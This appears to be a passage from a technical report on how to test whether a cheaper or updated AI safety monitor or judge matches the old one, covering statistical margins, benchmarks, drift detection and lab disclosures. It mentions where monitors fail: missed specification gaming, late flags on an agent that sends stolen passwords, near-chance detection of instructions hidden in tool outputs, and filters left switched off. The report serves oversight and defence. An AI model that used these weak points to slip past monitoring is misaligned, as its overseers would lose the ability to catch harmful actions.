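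None of these benchmarks tests an overseer. A developer should estimate p_d separately for harmful and harmless cases, using a pilot run of the old and new overseers.

### Equivalence claims without a margin

Singh also audited published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. The 16 eligible claims came from research papers, official model descriptions and software vendors' documentation. None had a margin declared in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave numbers that described the result. None was published with the models' answers to individual test questions, so outsiders could not run a paired test.

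Five claims gave too little information to assess, but 10 of the other 11 rested on enough questions for a 2-point margin, and would still have enough after the correction for two-sided tests. The exception was the paper that introduced GPTQ, which used 1,838 questions against a published requirement of 2,010, though that shortfall depends on an estimated p_d. Singh does not call any of the claims false. Most of these developers could have supported their claims by declaring a margin and running one more calculation on data they already had.

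Across the atlas, the tests were often too small to be conclusive. In 1,207 of the 1,707 comparisons (71%), they showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points. A developer who treated "no significant difference" as equivalence would have approved all 1,207.

### Recall, false alarms and many slices

Recall and the false positive rate need separate tests with separate margins. A 2-point margin may be reasonable for a monitor's recall, but Anthropic's two-stage monitor blocked 0.4% of harmless commands, so the same margin would let its false positive rate rise sixfold. With a margin of 0.1 points and a p_d of 0.5%, the false positive test needs about 31,000 harmless commands, which are much easier to collect than dangerous ones.

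Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare two diagnostic tests. *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity* (Shan, Amei and Young, 2015) found that approximate statistical methods pass too many bad diagnostic tests when samples are small. With 50 sick and 50 healthy patients, the rate of wrongly passing a worse test was 5.6% to 8.2% instead of the intended 5%. Exact methods, which use the probabilities of all possible results, stayed within 5%.

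A developer should test recall and false positive rate at 5% each and require both to pass, rather than divide the error between them as Shan and colleagues do. They choose significance levels that multiply to 5%, which allows about 22% for each. This keeps the overall error at 5% if both measures are exactly at their margins. But an overseer whose recall has fallen by the full margin, and whose false positive rate has greatly improved, would pass about 22% of the time.

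The same rule extends to slices such as harm categories. If every slice must pass, testing more slices lowers the chance that a good overseer passes without raising the chance that a bad one does. As *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* explains, the overall power is the product of the separate powers. With ten independent slices at 80% power each, an overseer with no true loss passes 11% of the time. Restoring overall power to 80% in the earlier example takes about 2,010 harmful cases per slice, or 20,100 in total.

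Searching many slices for damage risks false alarms, because some slices will look damaged by chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real damage, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Holm's correction keeps this chance to at most 5% by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Yang and colleagues used it for their 18 comparisons of neighboring judge models.

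Kübler and colleagues use another method, which tests the slice with the strongest evidence of loss. It calculates (b − c) / √(b + c) for each slice, takes the largest value, and simulates how often coin tosses would produce a value at least that large in any slice. If 18 of 24 flips in a slice are new errors, the p-value for that slice alone is 1.1%. Among 20 slices with 24 flips each, a result that extreme would appear by chance in at least one slice about 20% of the time.

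In the paper's simulations, the largest-loss test worked best when performance had dropped on only one task, while pooling all the flips worked best when it had dropped on many. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights passed the pooled test (p = 0.21) but failed the largest-loss test (p = 0.014). A developer worried about a rare harm category should therefore not rely on the pooled test alone.

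### Noise from repeated runs

Some verdicts change without a new version, as the repeat scoring of research proposals showed. Small rounding differences in the hardware and software can alter a verdict even at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four unchanged judges ten times each on one cloud platform. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found rates of 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though on only 29 questions.

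Comparing the old overseer with itself also checks the statistical procedure, because the true difference is zero. If significant losses appear much more often than 5% of the time, the procedure's error estimates are wrong. Kaplan (2026) calls this comparison a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*.

Repeated runs can also reduce the number of labelled cases the test needs. Suppose 4 of the 6 percentage points in p_d come from run-to-run noise. Running each overseer four times and averaging its correctness on each case cuts that part to 1 point, so the variance falls from 0.06 to 0.03 and the test needs 464 harmful cases instead of 928. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that run-to-run noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. The developer should average correctness rather than take a majority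 vote, unless the overseer will also vote in use, because a vote of four runs can have different recall from a single run.

The test should use the same settings and software that the overseer will run with once deployed. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it harmful. Training on advice that was three-quarters harmful made no measurable difference to the model's behavior when it reasoned before answering, but with reasoning switched off, its behavior shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. Singh changed only the rule for extracting a model's final answer from its text, and the model's measured accuracy on math questions rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

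Yang and colleagues ran their McNemar tests only on cases where both judges gave a readable verdict. This compares judgment fairly, but it would hide a new overseer's frequent failures to give a verdict. For a release decision, the developer should count each unreadable or missing verdict as whatever the surrounding software would do in response, such as allowing the action.

### Clustered cases

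The formula for n assumes independent cases. Test sets often contain several rewordings of one attack or several excerpts from one transcript, and an overseer that misses one is likely to miss the others. The required number then grows by a factor called the design effect, which *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives for equivalence tests:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ

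Here k is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. For a paired test, ρ is the correlation between their +1, 0 and −1 scores. If each attack appears in six versions and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3.5. The recall test then needs 3,248 prompts from about 540 different attacks, instead of 928 unrelated prompts.

Kaplan's tests have this structure, with six paraphrases of each question. To calculate confidence intervals, Kaplan repeatedly draws whole questions at random, with all their paraphrases, and recalculates the result each time. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) warns that such resampling needs enough independent clusters; ten thousand variants of five attacks provide only five.

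### Separate tests for calibration and bias

An overseer can pass the tests for recall and false alarms even if its confidence has become misleading. Singh notes that the same test works for any bounded score calculated case by case, if the variance of the paired score differences replaces p_d. The Brier score is one example. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the case is harmful and 0 if not). If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the margin is 0.01, the test needs 619 cases. Singh gives the math for this extension but did not validate it on real data.

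The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the overseer separates harmful cases from harmless ones. The expected calibration error is more specific to calibration, but the formula does not apply to it because it is not an average of case-by-case scores. A developer can instead resample the cases many times, recalculate both overseers' calibration errors each time, and compare the upper end of the resulting interval for the increase in error with a margin.

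For position bias, the developer can record whether each judge's verdict on a pair changes when the answers swap places. These yes-or-no results fit the original formula. If swapping the answers changes only one judge's verdict on 15% of pairs, the developer needs about 2,320 pairs to test a 2-point margin. The 419 pairs that Yang and colleagues used to measure position bias would support a margin of about 4.7 points, which is too wide to rule out a modest increase in bias.

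### Who sets the margin

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends setting the margin before seeing the data and basing it on a practical requirement or a known level of noise, not a round number. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) uses a margin of 0.02, close to the typical spread between training runs with different random seeds. Basing the margin on noise is reasonable for comparing research models, but it is a poor choice for overseers, since a more erratic overseer would be allowed a larger loss of recall.

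It is better to base the margin on how much harm errors do. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of 2 points for accuracy but advises a smaller one when a wrong action is much worse than a human review. If a monitor reads a million commands a day and one in a thousand is dangerous, a 2-point loss of recall means 20 more missed commands every day. That increases misses by about an eighth if the monitor already misses 17% of dangerous commands, and doubles them if it misses 2%.

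Margins borrowed from other work can be far too loose. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a trial of shorter and lower-dose antibiotic treatment in children that used a margin of 8 points. The trial's researchers weighed treatment failures against the benefits of using less medicine, a tradeoff that has no bearing on missed attacks. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes a margin of 0.05 in AUROC for a classifier of misaligned AI behavior. Shire and Kim's guardrail probes would all have met that margin, including the one whose false positive rate rose from 1% to 15%.

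The team that wants a cheaper overseer has an incentive to choose a wide margin. The people responsible for the consequences of missed cases should therefore set the margin and record it before anyone runs the new version. When a reviewer of *PRISM* (2026) suggested a margin of 7 points after the results were in, the paper labelled the resulting test exploratory. A developer can also report the smallest margin the data support, so others can apply their own standard.

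### Why rare harms are expensive to certify

Random sampling finds few harmful cases when harm is rare. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* gives a medical example in which measuring a diagnostic test's recall to within 5 points requires about 139 patients with the condition. If 20% of patients have it, researchers must examine 692 to find that many. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, finding the 928 harmful cases for the recall test takes about 928,000 randomly sampled prompts.

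Developers can write or generate harmful cases instead, but the results may not carry over to real ones. Anthropic's monitor, for example, missed a much smaller share of synthetic attacks than of the 52 real dangerous commands. Even if a new version gave the same verdict on all 52 commands, the true share of new misses could still be as high as 5.6% at 95% confidence, so the test could not show that the new version is within 2 points of the old one. Getting that limit below 2% takes at least 149 real cases with no new misses.

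Running both overseers on the same prompts can greatly reduce the labelling. Prompts on which they give the same verdict do not affect the difference in their error counts, whatever the correct label, so people need to label only the disagreements. If a developer runs both on 928,000 real prompts, and they disagree on 6% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones, people have about 9,300 prompts to label. The developer can then calculate the change in the number of misses and compare it with a margin such as 20 extra misses per million prompts. The developer cannot calculate either overseer's recall this way, because harmful prompts that both miss stay unlabelled.

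## A test suite for before release and checks in service

An overseer's accuracy can stay level while its recall, biases or confidence change, so a developer needs several tests for different kinds of damage. The old and new overseers should judge the same cases, so that any difference in their results comes from the overseers. An overseer can also change after release, for example when a provider updates a hosted model, so the developer has to repeat part of the suite while the overseer is in use.

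### What to put in the suite

| Part of the suite | Damage it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Human-labelled anchors, many of them borderline | Flips and changes in strictness near the threshold |
| Slices for rare harms | Lost recall in one category |
| Length sweep, with the harmful act at several positions | Misses and false alarms on long inputs |
| Swapped and padded answers | Position bias and verbosity bias |
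| Confidence checks | Overconfidence, and too few cases sent to people |
| Count of unreadable verdicts | Format failures that look like good or bad judgment |
| Production precision, settings and serving software | Faults that appear only in the deployed copy |

*Production setup.* The tests should use the exact quantized copy, prompt, output limit and serving software that the overseer will use in service. Helpful features of the test software, such as retries, can hide faults. When Zhang and Yang tested DeepSeek's v4-flash as a judge, the model could use up its output limit on reasoning before giving a score, so they reran those calls with a higher limit. That was reasonable in a study of scores, but a deployed system without the same retry would have received no verdict from those calls.

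Verdicts on borderline cases flip first, so borderline anchors reveal a change with fewer labels than random cases would. But a set with a larger share of borderline cases than real traffic overstates how many verdicts will change in use. Suppose borderline cases make up half the anchors but only 10% of traffic, and a new version flips 8% of borderline verdicts and 0.5% of clear ones. The flip rate is then 4.25% on the anchors but 1.25% in traffic. The developer should report flip rates for borderline and clear cases separately. The set should still include clear cases, because fine-tuning can reverse verdicts that the old overseer gave confidently.

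The labels should come from people. If the developer uses the old overseer's verdicts instead, every correction that the new version makes to them will count as an error.

*Rare-harm slices.* A gain in one category can come with a large loss in another. Yang and colleagues, who built AutoMonitor-Bench, fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model to detect insecure code. Its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to 0%, with a false positive rate of 3%. But it then missed 86% of specification gaming in code, where a model exploits a loophole in its task instead of solving it. A monitor trained on all the researchers' data still missed 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% for the original model.

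*Length sweep.* The developer can insert the same harmful act near the start, middle or end of separate copies of a harmless transcript, and keep one copy clean to measure false alarms. With 50 acts and lengths of 10,000, 50,000, 200,000 and 800,000 tokens, this makes 800 transcripts. One pass through them takes 212 million tokens, three quarters of them at the longest length. A developer on a budget could use fewer acts at that length, but the result would be less precise.

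The developer can test a judge that compares two answers by swapping their order and, in a separate test, by adding harmless filler to one of them. In their study of judge upgrades, Yang and colleagues added a fixed padding text and found a verbosity bias of 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. They recommend publishing the results of both tests with any judge's scores.

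*Confidence.* The developer should measure calibration error, count how many cases the new overseer would refer to a person at the current threshold, and check its accuracy on the rest. Fewer referrals save money only if that accuracy does not fall.

*Unreadable verdicts.* The developer should save every raw output, record whether the software could read a verdict in it, and state what the software does when it cannot. Yang and colleagues did not save the raw outputs or record which verdicts were unreadable in one of their own experiments, in which two judges debated which answer was better. If the software could not read a first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and if it could not read a later one, it kept the previous verdict. Debate appeared to raise accuracy by up to 32 percentage points, but the researchers could not tell how much of this came from the debate rather than from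 the default votes, so they treat the result as suggestive only.

A judge can also return a readable verdict that doesn't match the conclusion in its own reasoning. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning often disagreed with its score when it graded agent transcripts. They did not see this in Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, and used Opus instead. Comparing the reasoning with the score on a few dozen cases would reveal this fault.

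### Tools that generate altered cases

Writing all these variations by hand is slow. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses one language model to alter test cases and another to check the alterations. The tool can change the judge's prompt, its scoring rubric, the user's request or the answer under review.

Each alteration comes with an expected result. For example, listing the rubric's criteria in a different order should leave the verdict unchanged, while adding to the request a requirement that the answer does not meet should lower the score. The whole procedure works without human labels. Before testing the alterations, the tool runs the judge several times on the original cases to measure how often its verdicts change by chance.

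In one example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded 250 conversations from 1 to 10. Reordering the rubric moved the score by more than one point in 15.9% of cases, compared with 4.0% when nothing had changed. One conversation's average score dropped from 9.5 to 2.0. The judge also failed to mark down any answers that broke the required format.

Accuracy was a poor guide to these weaknesses. When judging math answers, the small model Gemma 3 4B was right on about 90% of the original cases but detected only 9% to 10% of the cases that the tool had deliberately made worse. When it judged pairs of answers to search questions, less than 0.5% of its verdicts changed on a rerun, but 14% to 16% changed after alterations that should not have mattered.

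MAWILE keeps the judge model fixed during an audit, so a developer comparing two versions has to run two audits. Both should use the same altered cases, because the model that writes the alterations can strongly affect the results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected 49% of the worsened math cases when Qwen3.8-Max had written them and 68% when Kimi K3 had. A developer who generated new cases for each version could mistake such a difference for an improvement. Hassell and colleagues note that a judge can pass every stability test while consistently applying the wrong standard, so these audits do not replace labelled anchors.

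The Judge Reliability Harness, from the research organization RAND, makes similar changes to answers. It can also edit an agent's transcript so that the agent breaks a rule or meets the grading criteria. It reads transcripts in the format of Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software.

Dev and colleagues tried this on 16 transcripts of each kind. Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 11 of the 16 added violations, while the other three judges each recognized 14. Gemini 2.5 Pro more often flagged violations that weren't there, accepting 12 of the 16 corrected transcripts while the others each accepted 15. Differences of three transcripts are too small to rank the judges, since Opus's true recognition rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 86%.

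The essay results only weakly support the researchers' conclusion that changes in formatting disrupt judges more than changes in wording. The judges averaged between 35% and 52.5% on the formatting tests, but only 37.5% when they regraded unchanged essays. Much of the apparent sensitivity to formatting may therefore be ordinary inconsistency, which is why a baseline of repeated runs is important.

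Automatic generation also works less well for harmful behavior. People had to edit 14 of the 16 transcripts to which GPT-4o had added violations, mainly because its safety training interfered. A developer building rare-harm slices should expect to do much of this work by hand.

### What monitor benchmarks cover and omit

AutoMonitor-Bench, which matches harmful cases with harmless ones, is a useful starting point for testing monitors. It has 1,172 cases on safety and permission violations, 962 on flattery and biased reasoning, and 876 on specification gaming.

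The same prompt change affects the categories differently. When Yang and colleagues told monitors to quote evidence for each accusation, the monitors missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms. The instruction helped little with detecting biased reasoning, where the evidence is often spread through the text. A developer who changes the prompt along with the model should therefore compare the results for each category.

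The benchmark has two main gaps. Most of its requests and responses range from tens to several thousand tokens, so it cannot replace a length sweep. It also measures only whether a monitor detects misbehavior, not whether the monitor correctly locates it in the transcript.

The timing of a flag matters for a monitor that blocks actions. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give an example in which an agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email and mails out the stolen passwords at message 68. They call the span from message 25 to message 68 the harm window. Ordinary recall would count a first flag at message 71 as a success, even though the passwords would already be gone. It would also count a flag at message 1, before the agent had done anything wrong.

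They therefore split recall into three parts:

recall = share flagged too early + share flagged in the window + share flagged too late

The researchers tested 17 monitor setups on about 6,200 simulated transcripts. In some, a user had split a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored a high AUROC of 0.95 on these attacks, but every monitor was poor at raising its first flag inside the window. A change to a monitor could therefore delay its flags without lowering its recall. A developer can check for this by recording the position of each first flag for the old and new versions.

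Scores on the benchmark also depend heavily on what the monitor has to judge. On attacks that hide instructions in a tool's output, monitors that judged the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.99, while those that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52, which is close to guessing.

### The 200-call anchor check

A full suite is expensive, so a developer may want a quick check first. Zhang and Yang propose one for judges that give scores. It uses 48 anchors, of which 12 are known to be sound, 12 are known to be flawed and 24 are ordinary cases. Scoring each anchor twice with both versions takes 192 calls. The developer then works through three questions in order:

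| Question | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Do the scores still tell cases apart? | More than half the cases get the same score, or the sound and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 SD apart | Withhold the new judge |
| Has the ranking changed? | The old and new rankings agree less with each other than either version's rankings do on a rerun | Rescore all cases, or keep the old judge |
| Have the scores only shifted? | The versions disagree on more than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions | Calibrate on the anchors |

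The order matters because each action is useful only if the earlier problems are absent. Rescoring, for example, is pointless if the new judge gives nearly every case the same score.

After fixing the separation and disagreement thresholds, the researchers tried the check on two pairs of hosted models. They scored each anchor three times with each version, which took 288 calls per pair.

| | GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek v4-flash → v4-pro |
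|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.96 → 5.25 | 4.75 → 5.48 |
| Separation of sound and flawed anchors | 3.52 → 3.11 | 1.78 → 2.12 |
| Changed pass-or-fail decisions | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Recommended action | Calibrate | Calibrate |

For the GPT pair, Zhang and Yang scored another 220 proposals to test the advice. The two versions disagreed on 32.7% of pass-or-fail decisions, so correction was needed. Calibrating on the anchors reduced this to 19.1%, although the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the results of their planned analysis. Calibration did not change which proposals ranked in the top 30%, because it kept the scores in the same order. They did not run a larger test for DeepSeek, so it is unknown whether calibration would have helped there.

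These trials did not test the second question because the researchers had not set a rule for rankings in advance. The rule in the table would probably have given different advice for GPT-5.5. On the anchors, the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.85, while reruns of the same version had correlations of 0.89 and 0.92, so the developer would have stopped at "rescore" and never reached "calibrate". The same is true of Qwen, whose scores mainly shifted together. The rule needs a margin for acceptable extra disagreement, or almost every new version will count as a change in ranking.

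The thresholds have a similar weakness, because Zhang and Yang chose them by convention and wrote them into the procedure after seeing data from the three open-model replacements. They later found that any disagreement threshold from 2% to 12% would have worked for all three, so the exact number mattered little in those cases. But three replacements are too few to establish that the chosen threshold will suit others.

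Results close to a threshold are also fragile. GPT's 12.5% is six changed decisions out of 48, and five would have triggered calibration. Only about 70% of smaller samples of the anchors gave the same advice. Separation was unreliable for Mistral, the judge whose scores had collapsed, because its value of 0.24 was close to the limit of 0.30. Resampling the anchors put it below the limit only 51% of the time. Counting identical scores worked much better, and with that count included, 32 anchors always gave the right diagnosis.

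Anchors can overstate a shift, as they did for Gemma, or understate it, as they did for GPT-5.5. They can also produce a harmful calibration. The old Gemma judge scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, too narrow a range for fitting a conversion from old scores to new ones. The fitted conversion increased the average gap on other proposals from 0.06 SD to 0.74 SD. Anchors should therefore cover the whole range of scores, and the developer should test any calibration on cases not used to fit it.

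The check is best for catching serious scoring faults before a developer spends money on larger tests. It cannot certify a safety monitor, because with only 12 flawed cases, a fall in recall from 90% to 80% would mean missing only about one more of them.

### Rescoring anchors in service

Once an overseer is in use, a developer can keep rescoring some anchors to find out whether it has changed. Sunkavalli tested a simple version of this on the essay judges. Both versions of a judge score the same m essays, and a paired t-test compares the results:

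t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √m)

With 20 essays, this test detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in 4% to 6% of tests. The exception was Claude Opus, whose scores had shifted by only 19 points out of 1,000. If the differences between its two versions' scores had a standard deviation of 47 points, the lowest in the study, t would typically be about 1.8 with 20 essays, just below the usual cutoff of 2.1. With 100 essays, t would be about 4, and the test detected the change 99% of the time.

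Tracking agreement with human scores was less efficient. With 20 essays, weighted kappa had a 77% chance of detecting the 133-point drop between two Claude Sonnet versions, and with 50 it had a 93% chance. Sunkavalli added these tests after registering the study's plan, so they are exploratory. The t-test also measures only the change in the average, so it can miss a change in ranking like Gemma's.

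Repeating such a test makes a false alarm more likely. If a developer runs it every week for a year at the 5% significance level and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 93%, even if the judge never changes. When the judge monitors a product, a false alarm may lead the developer to withdraw a product that has nothing wrong with it.

Li's *Who Drifted* (June 2026) offers a method that allows constant checking and also distinguishes a changed judge from a worse product. It works as follows:

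1. Before monitoring starts, choose 200 anchors with human scores, have the judge score them, and record the average gap between judge and human.
2. In service, have the current judge rescore one random anchor for every five new items.
3. After each rescoring, update a running measure of evidence that the judge has changed.
4. Keep a separate measure of evidence that the product's quality has fallen.
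5. When either measure reaches its alarm level, apply a fixed rule to decide whether to blame the judge or the product.

All scores are between 0 and 1. For each rescored anchor, the gap between judge and human is:

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

Let q be the average gap recorded at the start. The evidence that the judge has become stricter begins at 1, and each rescoring multiplies it by:

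1 + λ × (q − g)

λ works like the size of a bet, and the method sets it using only earlier anchors. If the judge has not changed, g equals q on average, so the factor averages 1 and the bet is fair. If the judge has become stricter, g tends to be lower than q, and the evidence grows. A second measure with the sign reversed detects a more lenient judge.

A result called Ville's inequality limits the chance that such a measure will raise a false alarm. In a fair game that starts with 1 unit of money and allows no debt, the chance of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1%. One of Li's datasets has five scoring criteria, each with one measure for stricter scoring and one for more lenient scoring. With these ten measures and an alarm level of 100, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, no matter how often the developer checks or how long monitoring lasts.

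For example, if q is 0.50, λ is 1 and a stricter judge always gives a gap of 0.40, each rescoring multiplies the evidence by 1.10. The evidence passes 100 after 49 rescorings, or 245 new items. Real gaps vary from anchor to anchor, so the evidence would sometimes fall.

### Blaming the judge or the product

A change in the product cannot affect the anchors, because they are fixed items with fixed human scores. A change in the judge can affect both the anchors and the measured quality of the product. Li's rule therefore gives the anchors extra time to respond:

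- If neither alarm sounds, report no change.
- If the anchor alarm sounds first, or within W items after the product alarm, blame the judge.
- If the product alarm sounds and the anchors stay quiet for the next W items, blame the product.

Li tested this in simulated streams of 1,200 items, using ratings of chatbot answers and of summaries, with a change after item 300. One test replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. The other kept the model but told it to score more strictly, with W set to 300.

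| | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New model, judge correctly blamed | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, judge correctly blamed | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarms with Li's method | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms with repeated z-tests | 75% | 67% |

The z-tests represent what Li describes as standard industry practice. After every new observation, the developer compares recent anchor scores with the original ones and raises an alarm if the difference is significant at the 5% level. On chatbot answers, 16 of 60 alarms came before anything had changed.

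The perfect score for the new model is less impressive than it looks, because the product alarm responds only to falling scores. A more lenient judge could not have triggered it and led the rule to attribute the change to the product. The stricter prompt is the harder test because it made a healthy product appear to get worse. In half of those 120 runs, the product really had deteriorated too. The rule still attributes the change to the judge then, because a changed judge is no longer a reliable measure of the product. The developer has to recalibrate the judge before checking for a real decline.

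The method needs enough anchors. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 items, it detected the new Gemini model in only 7% of runs. In a test with an artificial drop in the judge's scores, this smaller setup wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed, because the product alarm went off long before the anchors could reveal the change in the judge.

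Detection is also slow. On chatbot answers, the typical delay after the switch to the new Gemini model was 498 items, so the method can help guard against unannounced changes but can't replace testing before release. It also missed many real declines. When only the product got worse, it correctly attributed the decline to the product in 41 of 60 runs on chatbot answers. The full setup cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every item.

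Li's method combines anchors from all topics, which makes it less sensitive to a change in just one. A safety monitor would also need separate measures for harmful and harmless anchors. If the monitor began to miss more attacks and raise more false alarms, its scores would fall on harmful anchors and rise on harmless ones, and the average gap might not change.

### What laboratories have disclosed

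Anthropic has published the most detail about its monitors. According to ai.rud.is (2026), the company's August 2026 risk report describes two monitors for internal traffic, which run on different versions of Claude:

| Traffic | Monitor | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software | Opus 4.6, sees the output only | All |
| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6, sees the output only | 5% |
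| Impactful tool calls by common coding agents | Opus 4.8, sees prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8, sees prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Opus 4.8, sees prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

With this arrangement, the number of flags can change when traffic moves from one monitor to another, even if neither monitor has changed. The share of tool calls checked also limits how much a better monitor can help. If a monitor with 80% recall checks a quarter of tool calls, it catches a given harmful call 20% of the time. Raising its recall to 90% increases this to 22.5%.

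Testing one part of such a system shows little about the rest. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) added a clarification that its red-teaming, or simulated attacks, had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not all of it. A monitor may flag an attack that a later filter discards before any person sees it. The most useful figure is therefore the share of test attacks that reach a human reviewer.

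OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This is weak evidence of high recall, because employees may notice only the obvious cases. The transcripts could still serve as a regression test, since a new version that missed any of them would do worse on them than the old one.

An overseer can also fail because it is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were inactive for eleven months. Comparing model versions would not have revealed this. A developer can catch this kind of failure by regularly sending a known harmful test case through every live route and checking that the overseer responds.

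*Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic also paused training in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them. It designed the classifier to avoid rewarding models for evading detection. Most of the training has resumed, but some environments still need manual review and others need an updated classifier. Because some training depends on the update, Anthropic has a reason to define in advance what the update must achieve.

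### A comparison with medical devices

In the United States, makers of AI-based medical devices can agree on such conditions with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A significant change to a device's software normally requires a new submission to the FDA. Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in it without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

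The FDA's 2024 guidance for AI software recommends that the manufacturer describe each planned change, set out how it will develop and test the change, and assess the benefits and risks. The test plan includes the acceptance criteria, so the manufacturer cannot choose a convenient standard after seeing the results.

An AI developer could write a similar plan for a monitor. It might allow 8-bit copies made by a named method if recall falls by less than 2 points overall and no harm category fails its own test. The plan could also require the developer to keep the old version running until the new one passes. A new base model would fall outside the plan and need a full review.

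Two differences limit the comparison. The FDA is independent of the manufacturer, whereas an AI company that writes its own plan can also relax it. Device makers also usually control when their software changes, but a developer that uses a hosted model needs a fixed version from the provider. Otherwise, the overseer may change before anyone can apply the plan.
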